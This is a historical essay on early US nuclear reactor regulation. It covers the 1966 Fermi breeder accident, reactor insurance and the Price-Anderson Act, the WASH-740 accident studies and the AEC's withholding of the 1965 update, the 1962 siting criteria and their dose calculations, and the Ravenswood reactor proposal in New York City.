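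A safety feature caused the accident. Six cone-shaped guides under the core directed the sodium upward. If the core melted, they were also supposed to spread out the falling fuel so that it was less likely to form a critical mass. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that thin zirconium liners protected these guides from the heat of molten fuel. Two of the liners came loose, and the sodium carried them up against the bottom of the core, where they cut off about 97 percent of the flow to two fuel assemblies. Nearly 40 percent of one assembly melted, and about 25 percent of the other.

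The accident injured nobody, and Michigan News Source, citing the NRC, reports that no elevated radiation escaped from the plant. The reactor stood idle for nearly four years while engineers investigated, removed the remaining liners and installed equipment to detect such faults earlier. It then ran until 1972, when its fuel was nearly used up and the company closed it for good. The Power Reactor Development Company's *Supplement to Retirement of the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1975) describes workers still disposing of the blanket and the radioactive sodium.

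Brooks had predicted this kind of surprise, in which a small detail has serious effects. It had nothing to do with the instability in EBR-I that had worried the ACRS, and it did not seriously test the containment. It is also weak evidence that a prototype would have helped, because Touran dates the liners to 1959, three years after the permit, and a prototype built to the 1956 design might not have had them. Brennan was right that engineers would go on solving problems during construction, but the liners they added as a precaution against one kind of accident caused another kind.

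### The case for and against a conditional permit

The best argument for the permit is that some of the missing evidence, such as the results of Bethe's oscillator tests and the long period at very low power, could come only from the finished reactor. If the AEC had demanded all the evidence in advance, it might never have got some of it. Until the AEC let the company load fuel, the company was risking its own money and not the public's safety.

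But construction also fixed the site, since engineers can change a reactor's instruments, fuel or control rods after building it but cannot move it. The most cautious ACRS members wanted a prototype at a remote site before anyone ran a full-sized breeder near Detroit, mainly because they were uncertain about the Detroit site. Every month of construction made that option more expensive.

Construction also changed who had to justify a decision. In 1956 "insufficient information" was a good reason to refuse a permit, because the company would have lost little more than its design work. A few years later, an official with the same doubt would have had to explain why a plant estimated to cost $43 million should stand idle. The law still required the company to prove that the reactor was safe, but in practice the official would have needed strong evidence that it was not. Douglas repeated his warning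 when he dissented from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Morningside Renewal Council, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), noting that the reactor had never returned to regular operation after the accident.

We can't tell from the outcome whether he was right about the AEC. Its officials kept the reactor at very low power for more than two years, which suggests that they took the second step seriously. They eventually granted the license, but they would have done so whether the evidence convinced them or the investment swayed them.

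The AEC could have reduced the pressure by writing a stricter condition. The permit required only that the final design provide "reasonable assurance" of safety, which repeated the general standard. The ACRS had already named a requirement that engineers could measure, which was that the chain reaction had to slow down enough as the fuel heated up to prevent melting. If the permit had required that result, an official who wanted to refuse the license could have pointed to a failed test.

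## The 1957 accident study: consequences without probabilities

Nobody had to insure American reactors while the government owned them all. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 left private owners to pay for any accident, even if faulty government fuel had caused it. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, warned Congress that year that an accident could cost more than the entire assets of a contractor or an insurance company.

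### What the insurers would not cover

Insurers usually set premiums based on past losses, but there were none for reactors. In 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records. They reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be more serious than anything then known in industry. They worried most about claims from people outside the plant. According to Mazuzan and Walker, insurers responded by forming three pools, which together offered about $60 million of liability cover for each plant. Insurers had never offered another industry more than $15 million.

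In early 1957 the pools quoted Commonwealth Edison $250,000 a year for its reactor near Chicago. If that premium bought the full $60 million of coverage, it would have paid for one total loss every 240 years. The insurers did not claim to have calculated such a rate. They promised to refund much of the money after ten years if there were no sizable losses, so the price included a margin they expected to reduce as they learned more.

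The companies wanted more coverage than the insurance pools could provide. Hudson Searing, the president of Consolidated Edison, said in 1956 that his company would build its reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. McCune later said General Electric would stop work on Commonwealth Edison's plant if Congress did not act. Yet the same executives said a catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Representative Chet Holifield of California, a member of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, thought that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not take the full risk, the public should not have to take it either. He wanted the government to build the first reactors at isolated sites.

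### Halfway between zero and a billion

Almost everyone else agreed that the government should indemnify the companies, meaning it would pay claims above the $60 million. The AEC's staff proposed no ceiling, because they could find no realistic way to set one. The Joint Committee preferred a limit of $500 million. Its staff director, James Ramey, had suggested that figure to Senator Anderson because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. Anderson, who had once run an insurance agency, doubted that Congress would pass "a blank check." Harold Price of the AEC told the committee that neither $500 million nor any other figure had a sound basis.

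Commissioner Libby then weakened the AEC's case. In May 1956 he told the committee that if a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat released all its fission products, it might kill 20 to 50 people and cause $50 million to $200 million of property damage. Anderson asked why $500 million would not be enough, and Libby could only answer that conditions might be worse than he had assumed. A month later the AEC sent the committee new figures for larger plants. The damage could reach $900 million for a plant producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, the size of Commonwealth Edison's. The $900 million was well above the insurance and the indemnity combined, but the committee kept its ceiling.

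The AEC had the same difficulty setting a fee for the indemnity. Its staff proposed charging only $100 a year for paperwork, because they could estimate neither the size of the risk nor its probability. The Bureau of the Budget objected that free coverage would be a subsidy, so the AEC agreed to a "reasonable" fee that would consider the insurers' premiums.

### What the Brookhaven scientists assumed

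The bill did not reach a vote in 1956, and Anderson used the delay to ask the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for a thorough study of the damage an accident could do. Price and his deputy warned that on many crucial points they could offer little more than "intelligent guesses." Kenneth Downes led the work at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a government research center on Long Island, and his team finished in March 1957. The AEC's report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, soon became known by its document number, WASH-740.

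The scientists imagined a reactor of 500 megawatts of heat, enough to generate 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. It stood in a containment building near a large body of water, with its site boundary 2,000 feet away and a major city 30 miles away, about as far as Detroit was from Lagoona Beach. They assumed that it had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products. They then considered three accidents:

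- All the fission products escape from the core, but the containment holds. Under the best conditions nobody outside is hurt, and the public's losses come from evacuation and from land that people cannot use.
- The gases, the iodine and 1 percent of the strontium escape into the air. Between 2 and 900 people die, and between 10 and 13,000 are injured.
- Half of all the fission products escape. The deaths range from none to 3,400, the injuries from none to 43,000 and the property damage from $500,000 to $7 billion.

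The ranges are wide because the scientists calculated each release for dry and rainy weather, for day and night, and for two particle sizes. The same release could therefore kill thousands of people or nobody. The Atomic Energy Commission (1957) told Congress in its July report that in adverse conditions people could be killed up to 15 miles away and injured at about 45 miles. The imaginary city lay between those distances, so a reactor closer to it could have killed many more people. Contaminated land accounted for most of the $7 billion.

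Downes's team chose pessimistic values wherever they were unsure, but they declined to call $7 billion an upper limit because some combinations of weather and other conditions could be worse. The estimate supported the AEC's original argument against a ceiling, since the worst case studied would have cost more than twelve times the available money. But the AEC also noted that losses would not exceed a few hundred million dollars in the large majority of the accidents considered, and nobody could say how to weigh these accidents against the extreme one.

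That August, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, named after Representative Melvin Price and Senator Anderson. It kept the $500 million indemnity unchanged and included the 1957 licensing reforms. If damages from an accident exceeded the insurance and the indemnity combined, the companies would owe nothing more, and the victims would have to share the available money unless Congress voted more. Holifield quoted WASH-740 against the bill, but the House struggled to keep a quorum for the debate and passed the bill by voice vote.

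### Guesses about likelihood

Downes's team considered three ways to estimate how likely such an accident was. They could count past accidents, but reactors had accumulated only a little more than 100 years of regular operation. They could combine the probabilities of the separate things that might go wrong, but they had no dependable figures for these. The only remaining option was to ask experts.

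Some experts refused to give numbers. A few thought that such a calculation was impossible in principle, and others feared that a figure would make their knowledge look firmer than it was. Those who did answer gave these chances for each reactor in each year:

| Accident | Experts' guesses |
|---|---|
| Major damage to the core, with no release outside the reactor vessel | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
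| Significant release outside the vessel but not outside the containment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Major release outside the containment | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 billion |

WASH-740 warned that its probability estimates had "no demonstrable basis in fact." Everyone consulted for the study, including those who refused to give a figure, agreed that the chance of a major accident was "exceedingly low," but that phrase covered guesses that differed by a factor of 10,000.

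The authors then used the most pessimistic guess to compare reactors with cars. They imagined 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that killed 3,000 people:

100 × 1/100,000 × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year

For a population of about 170 million Americans, that meant each person had less than a 1 in 50 million chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year, compared with 1 in 5,000 for a car accident. The arithmetic was correct, but the reactor figure was based on a guess that was pessimistic only compared with other guesses. The deaths would also come 3,000 at a time, about once in a thousand years, which the average does not show.

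### An update that stayed in draft

The Price-Anderson Act was due to expire in August 1967. The coal industry, which was losing customers to nuclear power, attacked the act as a subsidy. At a hearing in 1964, Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before it requested an extension. Ramey, by then an AEC commissioner, said yes. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) uses the AEC's internal records to trace what happened next.

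Downes led the new study too. Clifford Beck, who had proposed the campus reactor in Raleigh and was now the AEC's deputy director of regulation, chaired a steering committee of AEC officials. Some members expected milder results because engineers had learned much since 1957 and added better safeguards. But reactors had also grown. The new study assumed a plant that produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity, at least five times the output of the plant in the old study, and a larger reactor holds more fission products. Downes's team also refused to assume that the safeguards would work. They defined the worst accident as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false." In their model, the core melted, the emergency equipment failed and a large hole opened in the containment.

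On those assumptions an accident could kill 45,000 people and contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also gives a figure of 100,000 injuries. The estimated property damage was $17 billion, about two and a half times the 1957 figure. The scientists soon decided to leave deaths and injuries out of their draft because the figures were very uncertain and would provoke a highly emotional reaction.

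If the AEC's officials published a study in which the safeguards failed, opponents of nuclear power would quote it. But if they asked Brookhaven to assume that the safeguards worked, the estimated harm outside the plant would be so small that the industry would hardly need an indemnity. They could have avoided both problems only by showing that the catastrophe was possible but rare enough to accept, and the Brookhaven team had declined to estimate its probability.

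Beck therefore asked a consulting firm, the Planning Research Corporation, for an estimate. The firm concluded with 95 percent confidence, from about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience, that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. If the yearly chance is p, the chance of getting through 1,500 years without one is (1 − p)^1,500, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 in 500. The firm believed the true rate was lower but didn't have the data to prove it. Wellock describes a second estimate, based on judgment, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, that ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's regulatory staff found both estimates useless.

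Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the nuclear industry's trade association, whose chairman urged the AEC to send Congress a brief statement instead. Commissioner John Palfrey at first argued for publication. The AEC was then considering reactors inside cities, on the grounds that their safeguards were reliable. It was also asking Congress to extend an indemnity that made sense only if the safeguards might fail. Palfrey told his colleagues that the AEC was in effect calling the risk small enough for city residents but too large for the companies, and that it would look even worse if it also withheld the Brookhaven drafts.

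He lost the argument and went along with the decision. In June 1965 the AEC told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that major accidents were less likely than before but that their consequences could be "substantially more" severe. Congress extended the Act for ten years. Ramey persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the study. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a proposed reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." Pesonen did not believe him and that October accused the AEC in *The Nation* of suppressing the study.

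The AEC released the drafts in 1973, after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. It had earlier refused to give them to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska but had promised a new study, which became WASH-1400. Walker thinks engineers lost little by not seeing the update, since it contained no major technical discovery. But the release showed that Pesonen had been right, and people who had trusted the AEC's denials now had reason to doubt its other assurances. This damage is hard to separate from that done by the AEC's hearings on emergency cooling, which had already hurt its reputation. Nuclear Monitor (2007), an antinuclear newsletter, was still citing the original study's figures fifty years later, marking the anniversary with a list of the worst-case deaths, injuries and contaminated land.

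### What a frequency would have added

WASH-740 gave engineers one clear result, that the public's safety depended mostly on whether the containment held. In 1965, Downes drew a similar conclusion from the update and told the industry's committee that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards." But the AEC could not determine from either study how much money or effort to devote to the worst accident compared with smaller ones.

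A hypothetical smaller accident that kills one person every 10,000 years at each reactor causes an average of 0.0001 deaths a year. If the 3,400-death accident happens once in 100,000 years, it causes 0.034 deaths a year, or 340 times as many. If it happens once in a billion years, it causes about a thirtieth as many as the smaller accident. The experts of 1957 gave both rates, so a regulator could have used their answers to justify giving either accident priority. Members of the public could accept that the probability was "exceedingly low" if they already trusted the AEC, but otherwise they had only the 3,400 deaths to go on.

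The experts who refused to give numbers could fairly reply that an invented frequency would have been worse than none. Officials would have used it in cost comparisons and speeches, and people would soon have forgotten that it was a guess. Later events supported them. A few years after the update, General Electric estimated the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed at about 1 in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff estimated it at 1 in 1,000. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities."

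But the Planning Research Corporation derived its limit of 1 in 500 from what the operating record could prove, and it stated how confident anyone could be in that limit. By the same reasoning, the AEC would have needed about 3 million reactor-years without a catastrophe to prove a rate below 1 in a million, so its confidence in safety had to rest on engineering judgment. Officials could have said so openly, though 1 in 500 would have frightened people. Hanauer scorned false precision but still wanted the AEC to attempt real estimates. When he helped plan its next study in 1972, he wrote that calculating the consequences alone "would be another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified."

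## The siting rule of 1962: turning judgment into a calculation

In the summer of 1958 the ACRS reviewed a plan for a small boiling-water reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant, the Rural Cooperative Power Association, had calculated what might happen if the whole core melted and all its radioactive iodine escaped into the containment. Some of the iodine would leak out. A person who stood at the plant's boundary for eight hours, in the path of the cloud, would receive 4,800 rem to the thyroid, the gland in the neck where iodine collects. (A rem is a unit of radiation dose that takes account of biological harm.)

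The AEC's staff and the committee agreed that accepting this figure "may imply approval of a standard which is much too high," but they had no standard of their own. Mazuzan and Walker report that the staff and committee recommended approval anyway, provided that the containment met its specified leak rate and the association acquired neighboring state land to enlarge the empty area around the plant. The committee admitted that it had relaxed its earlier practice on distance, and repeated that it disliked having a reactor of this size so close to a growing town.

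Commissioner John Graham asked in October what justified a shorter distance. McCullough, in *Determination of Reactor Exclusion Radii*, a letter to the AEC's chairman, replied that distance was not an exact quantity and seldom provided complete safety. Distance lowered the dose at the boundary and gave officials time to move people. Engineers could make up for a shorter distance with a containment built for four times the expected pressure, or a concrete lining to stop flying debris. McCullough conceded that such features were "not strictly equivalent" to distance, but wrote that the AEC put containments around power reactors because adequate distances were not feasible.

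The ACRS then tried to decide what dose it could accept. About 25 people near Elk River might receive the full 4,800 rem, and the members could not agree whether that was tolerable. Willard Connor suggested that "almost everybody in the vicinity should have a reasonable chance of escaping serious injury." Clifford Beck, who by then ran the AEC's hazards evaluation branch, said he would worry about anyone who received more than 25 rem to the whole body, or 200 rem to the thyroid, over eight hours. The chairman of the subcommittee wondered whether such a wide margin would overprotect the industry.

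### A draft both too vague and too firm

Utilities wanted reactors near cities because most of their customers lived there and transmission lines were expensive. The safeguard committee's 1950 formula required about eight miles of controlled land in every direction for a reactor the size of Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant near Chicago. Engineers had already begun to use containment in place of some of that distance. In the early 1950s General Electric enclosed a prototype submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, within 30 miles of Albany, in a large steel containment shell. Nearly every American power reactor designed after that had a containment. When Senator Bourke Hickenlooper asked in 1956 whether isolation might be wiser, Commissioner Libby answered that power reactors would rely more on containment, though always at a "reasonable distance" from major cities. No one had yet calculated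 how much distance a containment could replace.

In early 1959 Harry Newson, a physicist on the ACRS, described a way to calculate the answer. Connor interrupted to say that this would not be feasible in his lifetime. Beck preferred a list of factors with a few rough distances, and the AEC published one for comment in May. Its *Power and Test Reactors* (1959) gives a minimum exclusion radius of about a quarter of a mile, rising to between half and three-quarters of a mile for large reactors, which were also supposed to stand 10 to 20 miles from large cities.

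At a meeting with the AEC that June, industry executives complained both that the draft was too vague and that it was too firm. Titus LeClair of Commonwealth Edison asked whether Dresden was a "large" reactor. It was large in 1959, he said, but small beside a 500-megawatt plant. James Fairman of Consolidated Edison did not want to be tied to figures that might soon be out of date. Philip Sporn, who chaired the session, warned that any standard, however "broad and super safe," would be hard to change later.

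The history of boilers supported their view that firm rules were premature. Engineers had used boilers for more than a century, and many had blown up, before the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published its first boiler code in 1915. Even with that code to draw on, the society took from 1955 until about 1963 to write one for reactor vessels. The AEC had no comparable record of accidents to learn from in writing a siting rule, and it withdrew the draft.

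Working without a rule also caused problems. In 1960 the AEC informally turned down a site for a small reactor at Jamestown, New York. City officials complained that the AEC was holding them to requirements that had not existed when the talks began. Congress's Joint Committee took up their case, and the AEC's chairman, John McCone, promised the committee written criteria soon. McCullough testified at the same hearings that the ACRS had held back because it feared written criteria would "acquire a sanctity beyond their value."

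Beck's staff now tried a calculation, and they first had to choose which accident to plan for. Planning for the worst conceivable accident would have required putting reactors hundreds of miles from any town, while assuming that every safeguard worked would have allowed them anywhere. The staff settled on the maximum credible accident, which for a water-cooled reactor meant that a large pipe broke, the coolant escaped and the core melted. The core could melt only if the emergency cooling also failed, so they were in effect assuming that the emergency cooling failed but the containment held.

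The ACRS opposed putting Beck's figures in a regulation, though it did not dispute them. Its chairman, Leslie Silverman, wrote that no experiment could prove the figures accurate and that the public might take them as more certain than they were. The committee suggested that Beck publish the method in a technical journal as one expert's opinion. Beck told the commissioners that he expected the numbers to encourage research, because applicants would try to "beat the system" by showing that the true figures for their reactors were more favorable. The two sides compromised by calling the document a guide rather than a rule, though its title still contained the word "criteria." They also replaced the term "evacuation area," which sounded ominous, with "low population zone."

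### Three distances and two doses

The AEC published the proposed guides in February 1961 and received 34 formal comments, mostly from utilities and reactor manufacturers. It rewrote the text, copying whole passages from a version that the industry's trade association had drafted. The result, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reactor Site Criteria* (1962), appeared on April 12, 1962, as Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, or 10 CFR Part 100. An applicant had to assume that much of the core melted, and then use the containment's expected leak rate and the local weather to work out three distances:

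- The exclusion area is the land around the reactor where the operator controls all activity and where nobody normally lives. A person at its edge for the first two hours of the accident must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body or 300 rem to the thyroid.
- The low population zone surrounds the exclusion area. It must have few enough residents that officials could probably evacuate or shelter them in time. A person at its outer edge must stay within the same two doses while the entire cloud passes.
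- The population center distance runs from the reactor to the nearest edge of a town of more than about 25,000 people. It must be at least one and a third times the radius of the low population zone, and may have to be greater near very large cities.

The AEC took the 25 rem figure from the National Committee on Radiation Protection, an expert body. This was a dose that a radiation worker could receive once in a lifetime, in an emergency, without any change to their exposure status. The 300 rem figure for the thyroid had no such source. Charles Dunham, the AEC's director of biology and medicine, told the ACRS in March 1961 that there was no generally accepted emergency dose for the thyroid, and Mazuzan and Walker call the figure "completely arbitrary." J. A. Swartout of the Oak Ridge laboratory objected to it, pointing out that the radiation-protection bodies recommended a thyroid limit for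 workers of six times the whole-body limit. Applying that ratio to 25 rem would give a thyroid figure of 150 rem.

The AEC became more guarded about both figures during the rewriting. In *AEC Issues Reactor Site Criteria Guides for Public Comment* (1961), it said it believed they were "conservative values." In the final version, it dropped that claim and called them "reference values" for comparing sites. It added that neither was an acceptable emergency dose for the public, and that they applied to accidents of "exceedingly low probability," which it did not quantify.

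The third distance covered accidents worse than the credible one. In its 1961 proposal, the AEC wrote that even in such an accident, "the number of people killed should not be catastrophic." In 1962 it wrote instead of protecting people in large population centers from "excessive exposure doses." The trade association complained, correctly, that the factor of one and a third had no technical basis. It wanted a limit on the total dose to the whole population instead, and the AEC promised to study the idea.

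The AEC called Part 100 an "interim guide," but its section on the three distances is still in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations. Companies that have applied to build power reactors since January 10, 1997 follow a newer part of those regulations. In July 2026 the NRC proposed making the siting criteria more flexible. According to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, the NRC would still prefer less populated areas but would allow denser ones if an assessment of the effects on society justified them.

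### From the core to the thyroid

Many of the 1961 comments on the proposed guides attacked a sample calculation at the end, because its exact figures made the rest look rigid. The AEC removed the calculation and published it separately as Technical Information Document 14844 (TID-14844). *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) traces the radioactive material from the melted core to a person standing downwind.

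They assumed that the core released all its krypton and xenon, half its iodine and 1 percent of its solid fission products into the containment. Together these made up about 15 percent of the radioactivity in the core. At most distances the iodine mattered most. For iodine-131, the most important kind, the calculation for each megawatt of the reactor's heat output runs as follows:

1. A reactor that has run for a long time holds 25,100 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt.
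2. Half of this escapes from the fuel, and half of what escapes sticks to surfaces inside the building. That leaves 6,275 curies in the air.
3. The containment leaks 0.1 percent of its contents a day, which is one part in 12,000 over two hours. About 0.52 curies get out.
4. A wind of one meter per second carries the leak straight toward the person. The air is so stable that after 1,000 meters the cloud has a typical spread of only 50 meters sideways and 9 meters upward.
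5. The person breathes at the rate of someone at work, about 10 cubic meters in eight hours, and inhales about 0.13 millionths of a curie.
6. Each curie inhaled gives the thyroid 1.48 million rad, so the dose is about 0.19 rad. (A rad measures absorbed energy, and for iodine it is equivalent to a rem.)

The fourth and fifth steps come from a single formula:

amount inhaled = R × Q / (π × u × σy × σz)

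R is the breathing rate, Q is the amount that leaks out, u is the wind speed, and σy and σz are the sideways and upward spread of the cloud. Four other kinds of iodine bring the total to about 0.355 rad per megawatt. The largest reactor that can have an exclusion radius of 1,000 meters is therefore:

300 / 0.355 = about 845 megawatts of heat

The other two distances are much longer because the person at the edge of the low population zone stays there until the leak ends. By then, 72 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt have escaped, rather than half a curie. For an 800-megawatt reactor, DiNunno and colleagues gave an exclusion distance of 0.58 miles, a low population zone radius of 8.6 miles and a population center distance of 11.5 miles.

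Small choices had large effects on these results. The 1961 version used the average breathing rate over a whole day, about two-thirds of the working rate. When the staff switched to the working rate, the exclusion distance for a 600-megawatt reactor rose from 0.38 to 0.48 miles. The leak rate mattered much more. If the containment leaked 1 percent a day instead of 0.1 percent, the largest reactor allowed at 1,000 meters would produce only about 85 megawatts.

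The leak rate also explains how the AEC could accept much less land than in 1950. The 1950 formula assumed no containment, whereas the AEC now assumed that a steel or concrete building would hold in nearly all the fission products. The new method therefore gave Dresden a radius of half a mile instead of eight, even though it limited the whole-body dose to 25 rem, a twelfth of what the 1950 formula allowed.

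### One pessimistic assumption on top of another

DiNunno and colleagues listed their assumptions and estimated how far each might be wrong. Most made the calculated dose too high, but a few could make it too low.

| Assumption | The real dose could be lower by | The real dose could be higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the iodine in the building's air sticks to surfaces, which halves the dose | A factor of 3 to 10 instead of 2 | – |
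| Sprays and filters remove nothing | 10 to 1,000 times | – |
| The leak does not slow as the pressure falls | 5 to 10 times | – |
| The wind does not change direction | 2 to 50 times if the leak lasts for days, and about 3 times from meandering | – |
| The air is very stable | 5 to 1,000 times in the weather found about 75 percent of the time | A further amount at some sites, on rare occasions |
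| Walls and hills block none of the direct radiation from the building | 2 to 1,000 times in some cases, for the direct dose only | – |
| About 15 percent of the core's radioactivity enters the building | – | Up to 6 times as much could enter, and up to 99 times as much of the long-lived material |
| The containment holds | – | "Many orders of magnitude" if it fails at the start |

They also ignored particles that would fall to the ground on the way, which they estimated could make the low population zone two to five times too wide.

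Engineers call this stacking conservative assumptions, and it can produce a very large margin. Suppose the sprays and filters do nothing, but the iodine, the leak, the wind and the weather are all more favorable than the method assumes. The calculated thyroid dose at the edge of the low population zone is then 75 times too high if every factor takes its lowest value, and 2.5 million times too high if every factor takes its highest. These extremes would rarely occur together, and DiNunno and colleagues did not multiply their estimates this way. They wrote only that the real doses would probably be "many times lower" than the calculated ones.

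An analyst could therefore be fairly sure that the margin was large without knowing its size to within a factor of 30,000. That was enough to approve a site, as long as the containment held. But it was little help in comparing two sites or deciding whether a filter was worth its cost.

A containment failure alone could cancel most of this margin. In the example at 1,000 meters, one part in 12,000 of the airborne iodine escapes in two hours. If the building were open from the start and all the iodine escaped, the dose would be up to 12,000 times as high, or 3.6 million rem instead of 300. A favorable wind and some settling of the iodine would reduce the dose, but not to a safe level. DiNunno and colleagues stated that their result held only if the containment shell "remained intact." They had no estimate of the chance that it would fail, and the AEC did not seriously confront that question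 until later in the decade.

### Fifteen sites

They then applied the method to 15 proposed or already authorized reactors. Ten met both the exclusion distance and the population center distance, and five fell short on at least one.

| Reactor | Heat output (megawatts) | Exclusion distance, calculated / actual (miles) | Population center distance, calculated / actual (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | 630 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 9.9 / 14.0 |
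| Indian Point | 585 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 9.4 / 17.0 |
| Lagoona Beach | 300 | 0.31 / 0.75 | 6.1 / 7.5 |
| Pacific Gas and Electric | 202 | 0.29 / 0.25 | 4.6 / 3.0 |
| Elk River | 58 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 2.0 / 20.0 |

Dresden's exclusion distance matched the calculated one exactly. Indian Point, 24 miles from New York City, had less than two-thirds of the exclusion distance it needed, but the AEC's reviewers thought its unusual double containment made up for this. Pacific Gas and Electric's reactor fell short on both distances. Part 100 did not require the AEC to reject such sites, because an applicant could argue that other features compensated for the shortfall.

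Elk River passed the 1962 siting rule by a hundredth of a mile. By the rule's method, a person at the reactor's boundary would receive about 90 rem to the thyroid in two hours, compared with the 4,800 rem in eight hours that had alarmed the reviewers in 1958. The shorter exposure accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of four comes from assuming that only a quarter of the iodine, rather than all of it, is available to leak. The rest must come from differences in the leak rate, the weather and the boundary. The AEC had replaced one set of pessimistic assumptions with a milder set, so the association's figure was not necessarily wrong.

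The breeder reactor at Lagoona Beach passed easily, despite the ACRS's doubts in 1956. DiNunno and colleagues based their assumptions on a pressurized-water reactor whose containment held, so their method could not account for the committee's worry that an explosion in the core might break the containment. The AEC said in Part 100 that novel reactors should have safeguards that reflected "the lack of certainty that only experience can provide," but it gave no number for this and left it to judgment.

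The close match between the calculated and actual distances was deliberate. An index of the rulemaking papers, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FOIA/PA-2002-0171* (2002), lists a September 1960 comparison of existing plants with the calculated distances, five months before the AEC published the proposed guides, so the AEC's staff knew while drafting which plants would pass. DiNunno and colleagues described their distances as "roughly reflecting current siting practices," and the AEC added the population center distance after finding that it suited several projects already under review.

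Swartout's objection shows how much the rule's fit with earlier licensing decisions depended on figures that nobody could defend on medical grounds. With a thyroid limit of 150 rem instead of 300, Dresden, which the AEC had already licensed, would have needed an exclusion distance of about 0.8 miles and would have failed the new test. A stricter limit would therefore have put the rule at odds with the decisions it was supposed to summarize, though nothing in the published record proves that the AEC chose 300 rem for this reason.

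### What such a margin measures

There is a good case for fitting a rule to past decisions. The reviewers had thought hard about each site, and their combined judgment was the best evidence available. Once Beck's staff wrote that judgment down as a calculation, a city like Jamestown could find out in advance roughly what the AEC would accept. Critics could attack a particular number, as Swartout did, instead of a general impression. The AEC could see which plants did not fit the rule and ask why. These benefits did not depend on accurate numbers, and DiNunno and colleagues admitted that some of their results might be "relatively poor" approximations.

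But a rule fitted to past decisions could not show that those decisions were safe. No power reactor had melted in a populated area, so the existing distances had never been tested in the kind of accident they were meant for. If the reviewers had been too lenient in the 1950s, the calculation would repeat their leniency while appearing more precise. Silverman had given a similar warning, that the public would read too much certainty into the figures.

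An engineer usually measures a margin between two known quantities, such as the load on a bridge and the load that would break it. In the siting calculation, both quantities were uncertain. The calculated dose was too high by an unknown factor, provided the containment held, and the limit was a reference value that the AEC would not call acceptable. If two reactors and their containments were alike, a site that passed by a wide margin was better than one that barely passed, but nobody could translate the difference into a number of lives or a chance of harm.

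The method made it easy to calculate how much a new piece of equipment would shorten the required distance. In the formula, the dose falls with distance raised to the power of 1.5, so equipment that cuts the dose tenfold shortens the distance by a factor of about 4.6. An applicant with an 800-megawatt reactor could propose filters that removed nine-tenths of the leaking iodine. If the AEC gave full credit for them, the population center distance would shrink from 11.5 miles to 2.5. The AEC had said in Part 100 that applicants were "free and indeed encouraged" to make such arguments, and Beck had predicted that they would. Each time the AEC accepted one, it would give up some of the margin in the table and rely instead on the equipment working in an accident nobody had seen.

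## Ravenswood and Bodega Bay: two reactors stopped by unproven safeguards, 1962–1964

In December 1962, eight months after the AEC published its siting rule, two utilities asked the agency to accept special engineering in place of a good site. Consolidated Edison wanted to build a reactor in the middle of New York City, and Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) wanted to build one beside the San Andreas fault in California. Both companies gave up after the AEC's staff objected, so the commissioners never ruled on either application.

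### A mile and a half from Central Park

Consolidated Edison planned to build the Ravenswood plant on the East River in Queens, about a mile and a half from both Central Park and the United Nations. It would have produced 1,000 megawatts of electricity, about five times as much as Dresden. Walker explains that the company mainly wanted to reduce transmission costs, because it had to bury many of its lines in the city at about $3 million a mile. It also wanted to avoid the smoke from another oil-fired plant and the strikes that had interrupted its coal supplies.

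Under the method published with the siting rule, a reactor of this size needed an exclusion radius of 1 mile, a low population zone of 16.5 miles and a population center distance of 21.5 miles. The exclusion area at Ravenswood measured 675 by 550 feet. During the day there were about 28,000 people within half a mile and 5 million within five miles.

Safeguards would have had to make up the difference. If the reactor stood in the middle of its plot, the nearest boundary was 275 feet away. By the AEC's distance formula, the safeguards had to cut the dose there by a factor of about 80 to meet the limit. That factor fell within the wide range the AEC gave for sprays and filters, so a designer could claim the necessary reduction but could not prove it.

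The company relied mainly on a double containment. A concrete dome five and a half feet thick would enclose two steel shells, set two feet apart with porous concrete between them. Pumps would keep the gap below atmospheric pressure and return any leaking gas to the inner shell. Harland Forbes, the company's chairman, called the plant "the ultimate in safety" in Time's *Nuclear Energy Atoms Downtown*. He argued that a reactor was either safe to build or not, whether an accident would affect 500 people or 5 million.

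The AEC's staff examined the containment first, because if it failed, the rest of the design would not matter. Edson Case, an engineer in the licensing division, reported on a computer study of leaks, sprays and pumps. Later runs showed that people nearby could receive doses above those in the siting rule even if every safeguard worked as planned. The staff told the ACRS that demonstrating "a guaranteed essentially zero release" appeared to be an overwhelming problem. ACRS subcommittee members saw many ways for radioactive material to bypass the double containment, and thought that even a very small release might be intolerable at that site.

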